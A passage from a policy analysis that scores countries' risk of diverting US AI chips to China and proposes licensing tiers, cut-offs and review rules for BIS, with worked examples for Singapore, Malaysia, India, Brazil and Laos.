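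The risk that officials will choose scores for political reasons is harder to remove. Requiring evidence of a country's conduct towards China for any very high or very low score helps, as does ignoring arms purchases, investment pledges and help in unrelated wars. Officials could still pick the evidence that suits them, but they would have to record which evidence they used.

### Why language should not count

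Grunewald and Aird also considered whether many people in a country speak a Chinese language. They ranked this factor last at both the procurement and transport stages, and meant it only as a sign of where smugglers could easily operate and recruit. Of the five example countries, Singapore and Malaysia met this criterion.

The use of Mandarin in a country is not evidence of its government's loyalties. Mandarin is the main language of Taiwan, whose government has more reason than almost any other to deny China AI chips. Language is also a poor guide to where smugglers can work, since they can do business in English or hire an interpreter. Prosecutors have found alleged front companies in Florida and California.

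This factor also encourages exporters to suspect innocent people. Malaysia has about seven million citizens of Chinese descent. Even if 100 of them were smuggling AI chips, and nobody else in the country was, that would be only one in 70,000. A salesperson who treated a Chinese surname as a warning sign would almost always be wrong, and might approve a sale to a smuggler with a different name. A government also cannot reduce the risk by changing its citizens' language, so the factor gives governments nothing they can improve. The factor therefore gets no points.

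### Scoring the five countries

The scale describes how a government would probably respond if BIS showed it good evidence that AI chips were about to leave for China.

| Score | Likely response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops the shipment, and has strong reasons of its own to deny China the chips |
| 1 | Usually stops the shipment and shares information |
| 2 | Decides case by case, or the evidence conflicts |
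| 3 | Usually avoids acting unless the United States applies pressure |
| 4 | Refuses, or helps the buyer |

The best evidence is BIS's record of such requests, followed by the government's stated policy on AI chips. Polls, UN votes, debt and treaties are the weakest evidence. If these proxies are the only evidence for a country, it starts at 2 and can move only one point either way, so a score of 0 or 4 requires evidence of conduct. Taiwan would get 0 and the UAE 2.

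| Country | Main grounds | Alignment score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Acts against deception, but does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls | 2 | 1–2 |
| Malaysia | Asks for the US licence in its permit process; close economic ties to China | 2 | 1–3 |
| India | Border dispute with China; outside the Belt and Road Initiative | 1 | 0–2 |
| Brazil | Mixed proxies; no known request | 2 | 2–3 |
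| Laos | Heavy debt to China; Belt and Road member | 3 | 2–4 |

Singapore gets a 2 despite its close security ties to the United States because it might well hold a shipment with false paperwork but release one with honest paperwork. If BIS's records showed that Singapore usually found a way to help, its score should be 1.

Malaysia chose to make an American licence part of its own permit process, which is a real sign of willingness to cooperate with US export controls. Its officials have also spent years trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and China, and the regional survey suggests that many influential Malaysians would choose China if forced to.

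India's score applies only to chips bound for China. India has not joined the sanctions on Russia, so a score of 3 would be more realistic for chips bound there. Brazil's membership in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, is weak evidence of alignment with China, because India is also a member and still has an unresolved border dispute with China.

Laos could be more willing to help than its debts suggest, especially if BIS made the request quietly and the buyer was unimportant to Beijing. BIS could learn more from making one such request than from another year of polls and UN votes.

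## Combining the indicators into tiers

Each example country now has five scores, which BIS would have to turn into one licensing decision. The obvious ways of combining the scores all put Singapore and Malaysia at the top, but they place Brazil and Laos differently.

### Four methods

An equal-weight average adds the five scores and divides by five. A weighted average counts some indicators more than others, in this case 30% for direct evidence, 25% for demand, 20% for trade, 15% for enforcement and 10% for alignment. Direct evidence gets the most weight because it is the only indicator concerning smuggling that may have happened. Demand gets more than trade because Grunewald and Aird considered buying the chips somewhat more important than shipping them. A geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root.

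The table shows the calculations, with the indicators always in that order.

| Country | Equal-weight average | Weighted average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | (4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 3.20 | 1.20 + 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 3.50 | ⁵√(4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2) = 3.03 |
| Malaysia | (4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 3.00 | 1.20 + 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 3.30 | ⁵√(4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2) = 2.86 |
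| India | (2 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.20 | 0.60 + 1.00 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 2.35 | ⁵√(2 × 4 × 1 × 3 × 1) = 1.89 |
| Brazil | (1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.80 | 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.65 | ⁵√(1 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 2) = 1.64 |
| Laos | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.00 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.65 | ⁵√(1 × 1 × 1 × 4 × 3) = 1.64 |

The top three countries are in the same order in all three columns. Laos ranks above Brazil in the equal-weight average because its weak enforcement and closeness to China count for two-fifths of the total. The two countries tie in the other two columns.

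The fourth method is Grunewald and Aird's IAPS rule, under which a country counts if one of the two stages of smuggling, procurement and transport, is clearly feasible and the other is at least possibly feasible. The demand score can stand in for the feasibility of procurement and the trade score for that of transport, with 3 or 4 meaning clearly feasible, 1 or 2 possibly feasible and 0 not feasible. If the direct-evidence score is 3 or more, the stage that the evidence documents also counts as clearly feasible, because someone has apparently already carried it out.

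Singapore (4 for demand, 4 for trade), Malaysia (4 and 3) and India (4 and 1) are on the list, but Brazil (2 and 1) and Laos (1 and 1) are not. Grunewald and Aird reached the same answers in 2023. Brazil would join the list if its demand score rose to 3. Laos would join only if its direct-evidence score reached 3, the top of its plausible range. However, this version ignores enforcement and alignment, and it sorts countries into only two groups, where BIS may want three tiers.

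Strictly speaking, these scores should not be averaged, because they are rankings. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes methods that use only the order of the countries on each indicator. A simple version compares two countries at a time and gives each indicator's weight to whichever scores higher. India beats Brazil by 55% to 10%, with ties on the rest. Brazil beats Laos on demand (25%) but loses on enforcement and alignment (15% + 10%), so they tie again.

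The weighted average is the best starting point of the four, because officials can see how much each indicator contributed. It needs one correction.

### When one score should outweigh the rest

In any average, a good score on one indicator can offset a bad score on another. Suppose Country H has an excellent customs service and a government firmly opposed to arming China, so it scores 0 for both enforcement and alignment. It scores 2 each for demand and trade. Prosecutors have also charged two unconnected gangs there with smuggling at least 1,000 chips each, which earns a 4 for direct evidence. Its equal-weight average is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, lower than Laos's, even though nobody has found a case in Laos.

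Good enforcement should reduce smuggling, but the two schemes happened despite it. The weighted average raises Country H's score to 2.1, which is still lower than India's.

A geometric mean has the opposite problem, because a single score of 0 makes the result 0. Taiwan gets 0 for alignment, so its geometric mean would be 0 however many chips went missing there. India's alignment score could also plausibly be 0, and that one-point change would move it from third place to last.

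A common fix for zeros is to add 1 to every score before multiplying and subtract 1 from the result. This can change how countries compare even when none of their scores is zero. Brazil and Laos, which tied at 1.64, become 1.70 and 1.76. If Laos scored 0 for demand and trade, its result would be 0 without the fix and 1.09 with it. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, so a regulator would have trouble defending either figure to the country concerned.

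A better correction is to keep the weighted average but let strong direct evidence override it. A country that scores 4 for direct evidence, which requires two independent schemes or a conviction, would go in the strictest tier. A country that scores 3 would be kept out of the most lenient tier. A low score would not override the average, because investigators may not have looked for diversion.

Two schemes of 1,000 chips each are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that reach China, but investigators miss most smuggling. If they find a quarter of it, Juniewicz's middle value, then 2,000 detected chips over two years imply very roughly 4,000 smuggled a year.

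The main objection is that a government could avoid the strictest tier by not investigating. BIS could reduce this incentive by exempting cases from the automatic rule if the country's own government exposed them, while still counting those cases in the average. Singapore would then escape the automatic rule because its own police investigated the server fraud, but its average of 3.5 would still be the highest of the five countries.

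### Overlap, gaps and coarse scores

Two indicators that measure the same thing give it twice the weight. Across the five countries, the scores for direct evidence and trade have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. That looks like double counting, although five countries are too few to prove much.

The OECD handbook advises against using statistics alone to decide whether two indicators measure the same thing. In its example, an index of how ready companies were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still be different aspects of readiness. The same is true of the trade and direct-evidence scores. Smugglers probably choose busy ports, so the scores rise together, but a port's traffic and a criminal charge are separate facts. Scoring the same shipment under both would be an error,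 and the scoring rules already forbid it.

Filling a gap in a country's data with the average of similar countries is safe only if the reason for the gap has nothing to do with the missing figure. The handbook gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income. Similarly, a government might withhold customs records because they show suspicious exports, and outsiders have no statistical test for whether that is the reason.

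Laos shows how much missing data can affect a score. It gets 1 instead of 0 for both demand and trade only because nobody has tested its imports and exports for anomalies. If both tests found none, its weighted score would fall by about a quarter, from 1.65 to 1.20.

Combining scores into tiers can create false precision. Risk matrices, tables that turn ratings for likelihood and severity into a priority level, have similar problems. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (perhaps fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The demand scores can do this too. Malaysia imported about 83,000 chips' worth of processors in one month, four times the yearly amount needed for a 4, but it cannot score higher than 4.

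*Risk inversion* is worse, because the smaller risk gets the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example about fuel leaks. It can happen here too:

| | Expected demand | Unexplained trade | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country J | 20,000 chips a year (3) | $320 million (3) | 6 |
| Country K | 20,800 chips a year (4) | $34 million (3) | 7 |

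Country K ranks higher because of 800 extra chips, although Country J has nine times as much unexplained trade.

Scorers can also introduce errors. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports on a review of 30 papers that used risk matrices and lists "centering bias", a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, among the known flaws. The 25 scores here include seven 4s and no 0s, so any bias is against the bottom of the scale. The absence of 0s is partly deliberate, because a country that nobody has examined cannot get a 0.

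BIS should therefore treat small differences as ties. A one-point change in a single indicator moves the weighted score by 0.1 to 0.3, so the 0.2 gap between Singapore and Malaysia means very little. Cox also points out that little research has rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and the same is true of these scores so far.

### What each mistake costs

To set the cut-offs, BIS has to weigh the burden of licensing legitimate imports against the harm of missing diversion. Three tiers are enough: a standard tier with no licence requirement based on diversion risk, a watch tier in which exporters notify BIS before large sales, and a licence tier.

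The figures below are invented but realistic enough to show the method. Honest buyers in a country import 20,000 chips a year that no exemption covers. Smugglers move another 5,000 if the country is a major source of diversion, and none if it is not.

| | Watch tier | Licence tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to honest buyers, per chip | $100 | $2,000 |
| Total cost to honest buyers | $2 million | $40 million |
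| Share of diversion prevented | 20% | 50% |
| Chips kept from China, if the country is a major source | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Most of the $2,000 is the cost of delay. A $33,000 chip with a useful life of five years provides about $550 of use a month, so a three-month wait costs $1,650. The rest covers paperwork and the risk of refusal.

The value of keeping one chip out of China is much harder to estimate. The chip's price is one possible measure, but the harm to American security has no market price, and it probably also grows with the number of chips smuggled. Grunewald and Aird chose 25,000 chips a year as the point at which smuggling would partly defeat the controls, because that many could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 was trained on about the same number of A100s.

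Suppose BIS values each chip at $33,000. The watch tier is worthwhile if the chance that the country is a major source, multiplied by 1,000 × $33,000, exceeds the tier's $2 million cost, so the chance must be above about 6%. The licence tier costs $38 million more and would keep another 1,500 chips out of a major source country, so the chance must be above about 77% to justify the extra cost.

| Value of keeping one chip from China | Watch tier worthwhile above | Licence tier better than watch tier above |
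|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | Never |
| $33,000 | 6% | 77% |
| $100,000 | 2% | 25% |

Someone who thinks AI chips are decisive for military power will use the bottom row and require licenses for exports to many countries, while someone who thinks China will soon make its own good chips will use the top row and require none.

The requirements for a country could also depend on the chip. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider direct sales of H200s to China case by case, so it is presumably less concerned about smuggled H200s than smuggled B200s. BIS could require licences to export the newest chips to a country and only notifications for older ones.

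Exemptions make a large difference. If no buyer were exempt, licensing would cover 100,000 chips instead of 20,000 and cost $200 million. At $33,000 a chip, it would prevent $82.5 million of harm even if BIS were certain that the country was a major source.

More inspectors might be better value than either tier. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird thought roughly $50 million more for BIS would substantially reduce the probability of large-scale smuggling. Licensing would cost honest buyers almost as much, $40 million, in this one hypothetical country. Smuggling has grown since then, so the sum BIS needs now is probably larger.

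Turning these percentages into cut-offs takes judgement, because nobody has yet compared the scores with what later happened. The watch tier is worthwhile even when a country is probably not a major source, so its cut-off should be low. A score of 1.5, halfway between a little risk and a moderate amount, seems reasonable. The licence tier needs a strong case, which suggests a cut-off of 3.0, where the average indicator shows considerable risk. A regulator who valued each chip at $100,000 should lower the licence cut-off, and India would be the first of the five to move up to that tier.

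### The completed scores

The ranges in this table show the weighted score if every indicator were at the bottom, or the top, of its plausible range.

| Country | Direct evidence | Demand | Trade | Enforcement | Alignment | Weighted score | Range | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.50–3.50 | Licence |
| Malaysia | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.30 | 2.75–3.75 | Licence |
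| India | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.35 | 1.55–3.15 | Watch |
| Brazil | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.20–2.50 | Watch |
| Laos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.65 | 0.65–2.80 | Watch |

These scores support BIS's decision to require licences for Singapore and Malaysia, though they do not support requiring them for Brazil but not India. India scores higher than Brazil on all three averages and passes the IAPS rule, which Brazil fails. BIS may have unpublished evidence about Brazil, or it may be more worried about remote access, which these scores do not measure.

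Putting Laos in the watch tier would not remove the licence requirement it already faces as a D:1 country. That requirement rests on national-security grounds as well as diversion risk.

### Moving the weights

All weights, including equal ones, are value judgements, as the OECD handbook says. The test raises and lowers each weight by ten percentage points and scales the other four to keep the total at 100%. For example, if direct evidence falls from 30% to 20%, the other four weights are each multiplied by 80 ÷ 70.

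| Changed weight | Singapore | Malaysia | India | Brazil | Laos | Countries that change tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence 20% | 3.43 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.74 | 1.74 | None |
| Direct evidence 40% | 3.57 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 1.56 | 1.56 | None |
| Demand 15% | 3.43 | 3.21 | 2.13 | 1.60 | 1.74 | None |
| Demand 35% | 3.57 | 3.39 | 2.57 | 1.70 | 1.56 | None |
| Trade 10% | 3.44 | 3.34 | 2.52 | 1.73 | 1.73 | None |
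| Trade 30% | 3.56 | 3.26 | 2.18 | 1.57 | 1.57 | None |
| Enforcement 5% | 3.68 | 3.45 | 2.27 | 1.49 | 1.37 | Brazil and Laos, to standard |
| Enforcement 25% | 3.32 | 3.15 | 2.43 | 1.81 | 1.93 | None |
| Alignment 0% | 3.67 | 3.44 | 2.50 | 1.61 | 1.50 | None |
| Alignment 20% | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 1.69 | 1.80 | None |

Only one in ten changes to the indicator weights moves any country to a different tier. Brazil and Laos leave the watch tier when enforcement has very little weight, because they are there largely due to weak enforcement.

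A country's tier depends more on its scores than on the weights. With the original weights, Brazil drops to the standard tier if its direct-evidence score is 0 instead of 1. Laos drops if any one of its three scores of 1 becomes 0. No single change within the plausible ranges moves Singapore, Malaysia or India to another tier, though several together could. BIS would therefore learn more from checking Laos's trade data than from debating whether to weight trade at 20% or 25%.

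If BIS still wants better weights, the handbook describes a simple method in which each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. BIS could ask its licensing officers and overseas inspectors to do this separately, then rerun the test with the most extreme answers.

### What each tier should trigger

| Tier | Entry | Before export | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Below 1.5 | No licence based on diversion risk | Occasional random checks |
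| Watch | 1.5 to just under 3.0, or direct evidence of 3 | The exporter notifies BIS 30 days before a sale that takes a buyer over 100 chips in a year, and BIS can stop it | A check on each new large buyer within six months |
| Licence | 3.0 or more, or direct evidence of 4 | A licence for every sale, except to buyers BIS has verified | Random serial-number checks, including on exempt buyers |

The worldwide licence requirements for Chinese-owned buyers and for large rentals to Chinese companies would still apply in every tier.

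The 100-chip limit should cover all companies under common ownership. Smugglers could still use unconnected shell companies, but they would need four of them to buy 400 chips without a notification.

Exempting verified buyers would be fairer, and probably safer, than exempting American-owned buyers, as the BIS rule of November 2026 does. A Malaysian cloud company whose servers BIS had inspected would qualify, and an American subsidiary that could not account for its chips would lose its exemption.

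BIS also has to be able to carry out what the tiers require. In the example above, 20,000 chips a year would come to 50 orders of 400. If BIS visited the buyer before approving each order, it would make 50 advance visits in one country, nearly as many as the 54 it made worldwide in fiscal year 2025. BIS should save advance visits for new buyers and large orders until it has more staff.

### What BIS should publish

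The Brazilian Report complained that the November rule "never explains why" Brazil is on the list. A useful explanation could fit on one page:

| Item | What BIS could publish about Brazil, using the scores above |
|---|---|
| Result | Watch tier, with a score of 1.65 and a range of 1.20 to 2.50 |
| Main reason | Its export law does not clearly cover AI chips (enforcement score 3) |
| Evidence of diversion | No known case (score 1) |
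| Missing information | No published test of its trade in AI servers |
| What would move it to the standard tier | A rule like Malaysia's, plus evidence that Brazil usually stops suspicious shipments when asked |
| What would move it to the licence tier | Charges in two independent schemes of at least 1,000 chips each |
| Reply | The Brazilian government's response, and any score BIS changed because of it |

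The rule alone would lower Brazil's score to exactly 1.50, so Brazil would also need to improve its alignment score from 2 to 1. Brazil could dispute each of these entries more easily than a phrase like "higher-than-normal risk".

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the government's reply to Singapore's listing, which cites the country's strong rule of law and says Singapore does not condone companies that use their links to the country to break other countries' laws. Published scores would show that this argument is not enough. Even if BIS accepted it completely and gave Singapore 0 for both enforcement and alignment, the country would still score 3.0. Its government would do better to challenge the evidence about particular shipments.

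That result also shows a weakness in the weights, since a government that does everything right might stay in the licence tier because its port is busy. BIS can still reward such a government within the tier, for instance by accepting Singapore's inspections when deciding which buyers to exempt.

BIS cannot put classified evidence in a public score, and it may want to treat an ally more leniently for strategic reasons. In both cases, it should publish the tier the scores imply and the tier it chose, and state whether intelligence or strategy explains the difference. If Brazil's entry said "moved up on classified evidence", for example, Brazil would learn little about the evidence, but members of Congress would know which decision to ask about in a closed hearing.

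## Testing the tiers and revising them

One test of a list of risky countries is whether diversion later turns up there. Three lists can be compared this way: the ten likely smuggling routes that Grunewald and Aird named for IAPS in October 2023, the countries where Burga wanted a tighter limit on small orders in 2025, and the five countries in the November 2026 rule.

### Three lists and the evidence since

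Burga's list is by far the longest because it includes all of Country Groups D:1 and D:4. The table leaves out the dozens of countries that appear only on that list, such as Laos and Kazakhstan.

| Country | IAPS, 2023 | Burga, 2025 | November 2026 rule | Evidence made public since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Charges in several cases |
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Charges in several cases; a seller's serial numbers |
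| Thailand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Charges over 400 A100s; an untested allegation worth billions |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary; no charges |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes (D:1) | Not among the five | Shipment records |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes (D:4) | Not among the five | None known |
| UAE | Yes | Yes (D:4 at the time) | Not among the five | None known |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | Shipment records; a press report of sales to Russia |
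| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No | None known |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | No | Three people detained over alleged server smuggling |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes | None known |

The November list has fewer gaps than it seems to because the same rule restored the licence requirements for D:1 and D:4, as Morrison Foerster explains. Vietnam was in D:1 and Saudi Arabia in D:4 when Burga wrote, so exporters to both still need licences unless BIS has moved them since. BIS removed the UAE from D:4 in July 2026, for example, but kept the requirement for most buyers there. That leaves India, the Philippines and Taiwan as the only IAPS countries without a country-based requirement.

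The IAPS list has held up well. Six of its ten countries have since been linked to diversion by charges, detentions or shipment records, and none of the main public cases runs through the other six countries that Grunewald and Aird studied. If the six countries with cases had been drawn at random from all sixteen, the chance that all six would be on the list would be under 3%. Some of the shipments had already happened by October 2023, though, so part of the list's success was in identifying existing diversion rather than predicting it. Simply naming South-East Asia's six largest economies, which requires no knowledge of chips, also does quite well, with four of the six correct.

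Burga's list includes five of the six countries. He excluded the sixth, Taiwan, because it is an ally. But he had two more years of evidence to draw on, and a list of dozens of countries will include many of the relevant ones simply because it is long.

The November list is too new to test as a forecast. Gigabyte's announcement about its Malaysian customer came eleven days after the rule took effect, but it concerned servers that had shipped a year earlier. Judged against what BIS could already have known, the list appears to cover a larger share of alleged diversion by volume than by number of countries. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand account for most of the alleged diversion linked to a named third country. All three lists include these countries, so comparing the lists by volume cannot determine which is best.

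### Brazil on the list, India off it

In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that four of the five countries (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia) face the curbs because they acted as transshipment networks.

The public evidence for including Indonesia is the weakest of the four. Including it is still defensible because the Indonesian island of Batam is a short ferry ride from Singapore, and listing neighbours together makes it harder for smugglers to move from one to another. The same argument would apply to the Philippines, which BIS left out.

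None of this explains why the list includes Brazil, its only Latin American country. The Brazilian Report suggests the reason is the data centre at Pecém for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. This is an inference, as neither the rule's summary nor BIS's press release mentions the site. Souza draws the same connection in *Data center no Brasil* and argues that the rule targets computing power that Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

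One feature of the rule seems to count against the Pecém explanation. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and recommending videos is what TikTok is best known for. But BIS attached that exemption only to the remote-access control. Suppose a Brazilian company buys 5,000 AI chips and rents them to ByteDance to recommend videos:

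- The rule on Chinese-owned buyers does not apply, because the buyer is Brazilian.
- The remote-access control does not apply, because the chips run a recommender system.
- The country requirement does apply, because the chips are going to Brazil.

Listing Brazil therefore closes a gap and lets BIS ask whether the same chips could also train large models. This makes the Pecém explanation more plausible than it first appears. *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* (Machado da Costa, 2026) likewise warns that the exemption does not guarantee the site its chips.

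Banks are reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for the project because of the licence requirement, although construction continues, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026). Machado da Costa reports that the restrictions had already affected $480 million of ByteDance-linked financing in Asia. Neither report is evidence of why BIS listed Brazil, since banks would worry about a missing licence whatever BIS's reason for requiring one.

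If Pecém is the reason, a country-wide requirement is poorly targeted. BIS could instead have asked data centres to report any recommender system above the remote-access threshold. That would also cover a ByteDance site in Chile or Norway, and would spare Brazilian buyers with no connection to ByteDance. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, names universities and research centres among those who may face extra procedures. Queiroz adds the private data centres that Brazil is trying to attract through its Redata incentive programme.

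The rule's summary gives no reason for leaving India out, but there are some reasonable ones. The documented shipments are small, the one large report concerns Russia, and India has its own dispute with China. India's weighted score of 2.35 is well below the licence tier's cut-off, so leaving it off the list would be defensible if Brazil, which scores lower, were not on it.

### What the listed countries replied

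Ang collected the first reactions, and BIS can check much more in some of them than in others. Singapore defended its reputation and said it was going through the details with US authorities and working with affected companies. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely impact on operations and investment.

Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and promised that it would look more closely at companies, especially data centres. In six months, BIS can ask how many companies Thai officials have inspected and what they found.

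Malaysia took the most useful step three days before BIS released the rule. MITI, the trade ministry, said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country again and, if so, whether lawfully. If MITI publishes the results, they could do more to settle Malaysia's score than any foreign estimate. Indonesia has also done more than its reply suggests. Its officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary during an inquiry the FBI had requested and found server racks without their graphics processors. The chips may never have been installed there, but their absence does not show where they went.

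In Brazil, the software industry association ABES responded the day after the rule came out. Lucas reports that it warned of higher costs, less investment in AI and unequal treatment of Brazilian and American companies. It also urged government and business to approach Washington together. These objections concern the rule's burden, so they would not change Brazil's diversion score, but they should be considered when deciding what a tier requires.

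### Few cases, and smugglers who move

Any test of this kind rests on a handful of cases, and one surprise can change the result. Suppose BIS had turned its scores into forecasts of whether a scheme of at least 1,000 chips would come to light in each country over two years. These figures are invented:

| Country | Forecast using the scores | Same forecast for everyone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
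| Singapore | 70% | 40% | Yes |
| Malaysia | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| India | 25% | 40% | No |
| Brazil | 5% | 40% | No |
| Laos | 5% | 40% | No |

The *Brier score*, a standard way to grade such forecasts, averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The forecast using the scores gets 0.04 and the uniform one gets 0.24. If prosecutors also found one scheme in Brazil, those figures would rise to 0.22 and 0.28, and most of the gap would disappear. BIS would therefore need forecasts for many countries over several years before the grades meant much. It should still write its forecasts down, because otherwise officials can always claim afterwards that they expected what happened.

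The outcomes also depend on where investigators look, which random checks can partly correct. If BIS picks 300 serial numbers at random from all the AI chips exported to a country, and every chip turns up, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. (If 1% were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) In a country with 10,000 chips, that rules out losses above about 100. In a country with 300,000, it rules out only losses above about 3,000, so BIS would need to check about 900 chips to rule out a loss of 1,000.

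Random checks also miss chips that only pass through a country. The chips in the ALX and Janford cases allegedly came from American buyers and only passed through Malaysia, so they would not be on a list of chips exported to Malaysian customers. The checks test the procurement stage of diversion and reveal almost nothing about transport.

Listing a country can also deter the smuggling that would have shown the listing was right. Grunewald and Aird named Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same month that BIS extended its licence requirements to both, and no public case has since involved either. The requirement may have deterred smugglers or sent them elsewhere, or the Gulf may never have been an important route. The requirement did not stop all smuggling, because restricted chips still went through Vietnam, which faced it too.

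The best evidence that diversion routes move comes from the sanctions on Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new routes through neighbouring countries took only two to four months to set up. The evidence for AI chips is thinner and mixed. Gigabyte's servers went to Malaysia after the country introduced its permit rule, so at least one suspected route did not move immediately.

Buyers can also change their method while staying in the same country. Quartz (2026) discusses whether Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia after BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. If they did, they had less need of smugglers, and a fall in smuggling from Malaysia would not have meant that China was getting fewer chips.

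Displacement can make strict licensing not worth its cost. In the worked example for setting the cut-offs, the licence tier kept 1,500 more chips from China than the watch tier did, at an extra cost of $38 million. At $33,000 a chip, the benefit was $49.5 million. If just over 23% of those chips reached China through another country, the benefit would fall below the cost, even if BIS were certain that the first country was a major source. At $100,000 a chip, licensing would still be worthwhile with displacement of up to about 75%. BIS should therefore judge the November list by diversion across the whole region, because a drop in Malaysia alone could reflect displacement to its neighbours.

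### When to review a tier

The Russian case suggests that an annual review would be too slow, because smugglers could set up a new route and use it for most of a year. A reasonable timetable would be to check trade data every quarter and rescore listed countries and their neighbours every six months, and all others once a year. For the November list, the quarterly check should start with server exports from Taiwan to the Philippines, Vietnam and India. A rise would be ambiguous at first, since honest data-centre companies will also move projects away from countries where they have to wait for licences.

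Some events should not wait for the timetable:

| Event | What BIS should do |
|---|---|
| Charges or traceable records reveal a new scheme of at least 1,000 chips | Rescore direct evidence within 30 days |
| A court rejects the facts behind a case that supports a score | Rescore direct evidence within 30 days |
| Three or more of 300 randomly chosen chips are missing | Visit every large buyer in the country |
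| Server imports double within a quarter in a listed country's neighbour | Identify the buyers and require notice of large sales |
| A government blocks an end-use check for 60 days | Rescore enforcement |
| A new law on AI chip exports takes effect | Rescore the law now and its results after a year |

Officials can easily neglect the second event because they have little reason to hurry when a case fails, whereas new charges give them an obvious reason to act.

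The exemption for schemes that a country's own authorities expose should apply to these early reviews too. Otherwise Malaysia would be better off if its customs check found nothing.

### How a country gets out

BIS's summary of the November rule describes how the Secretary of Commerce can add a country, but it mentions no way to remove one. A country with no prospect of removal has less reason to improve. The 2010 Iran law did include a way to remove countries.

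For the tiers here, a country could move down one tier when it meets three conditions:

1. Its score is below the cut-off at two six-monthly reviews in a row.
2. A random check of chips finds no more than the odd one missing.
3. It is not blocking any end-use checks.

Singapore is a useful example because its oldest evidence will soon be given less weight. Suppose the server fraud and ALX cases were the only ones that counted, and reviews took place every June and December. The server fraud case passes the two-year mark in February 2027, which lowers Singapore's direct-evidence score to 3. The ALX case passes it in July, which lowers the score to 2.

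| Review | Singapore's score without reform | With a permit law and a record of helping BIS |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 3.20 | 2.95 |
| December 2027 | 2.90 | 2.65 |
| June 2028 | 2.90 | 2.65 |
| Earliest move to the watch tier | June 2028 | December 2027 |

The reformed column lowers both the enforcement and alignment scores from 2 to 1. The Earthmade charges could delay both dates, depending on when the last of those servers passed through Singapore.

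Without the second condition, Singapore could leave the licence tier only because nobody had found a recent case. In this example, reform would bring the move forward by only six months, a weak incentive to pass a difficult law. BIS could add smaller rewards along the way, such as faster licence decisions for buyers that Singapore's own inspectors have visited.

For a year after a country moves to a lower-risk tier, BIS should be able to move it back without repeating the full procedure. That makes it less risky to move a country down early.

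### Laws that nobody uses

Malaysia's permit rule may be another example, besides the UAE's 2007 law, of a government responding to the threat of a listing. Malaysia introduced the rule in July 2025, the same month that news of the draft American rule on Malaysia and Thailand came out. The timing suggests a link, but the threat may not have been the cause.

The Malaysian example also shows both ways the incentive can fail. The government acted quickly, but BIS listed the country sixteen months later anyway, so another government might conclude that reform brings no benefit. BIS could reply that the permit rule had little effect, since Gigabyte's servers are now reportedly in Shanghai. Both arguments have merit, and clear exit terms published in 2025 would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

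The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has long dealt with a similar problem. It keeps a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and agrees an action plan with each. It rates a country's laws separately from their results, and sends a team to check the reforms in person before removing the country from the list. The UAE was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024.

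BIS could copy the separate ratings and the visit. A country that passed a new law would get small benefits at once, such as the faster licence decisions, but a move to a lower tier would depend on how officials use the law. This is hard to apply to countries like Brazil, which may have no smuggling to prosecute, so it would be unreasonable to demand convictions from them.

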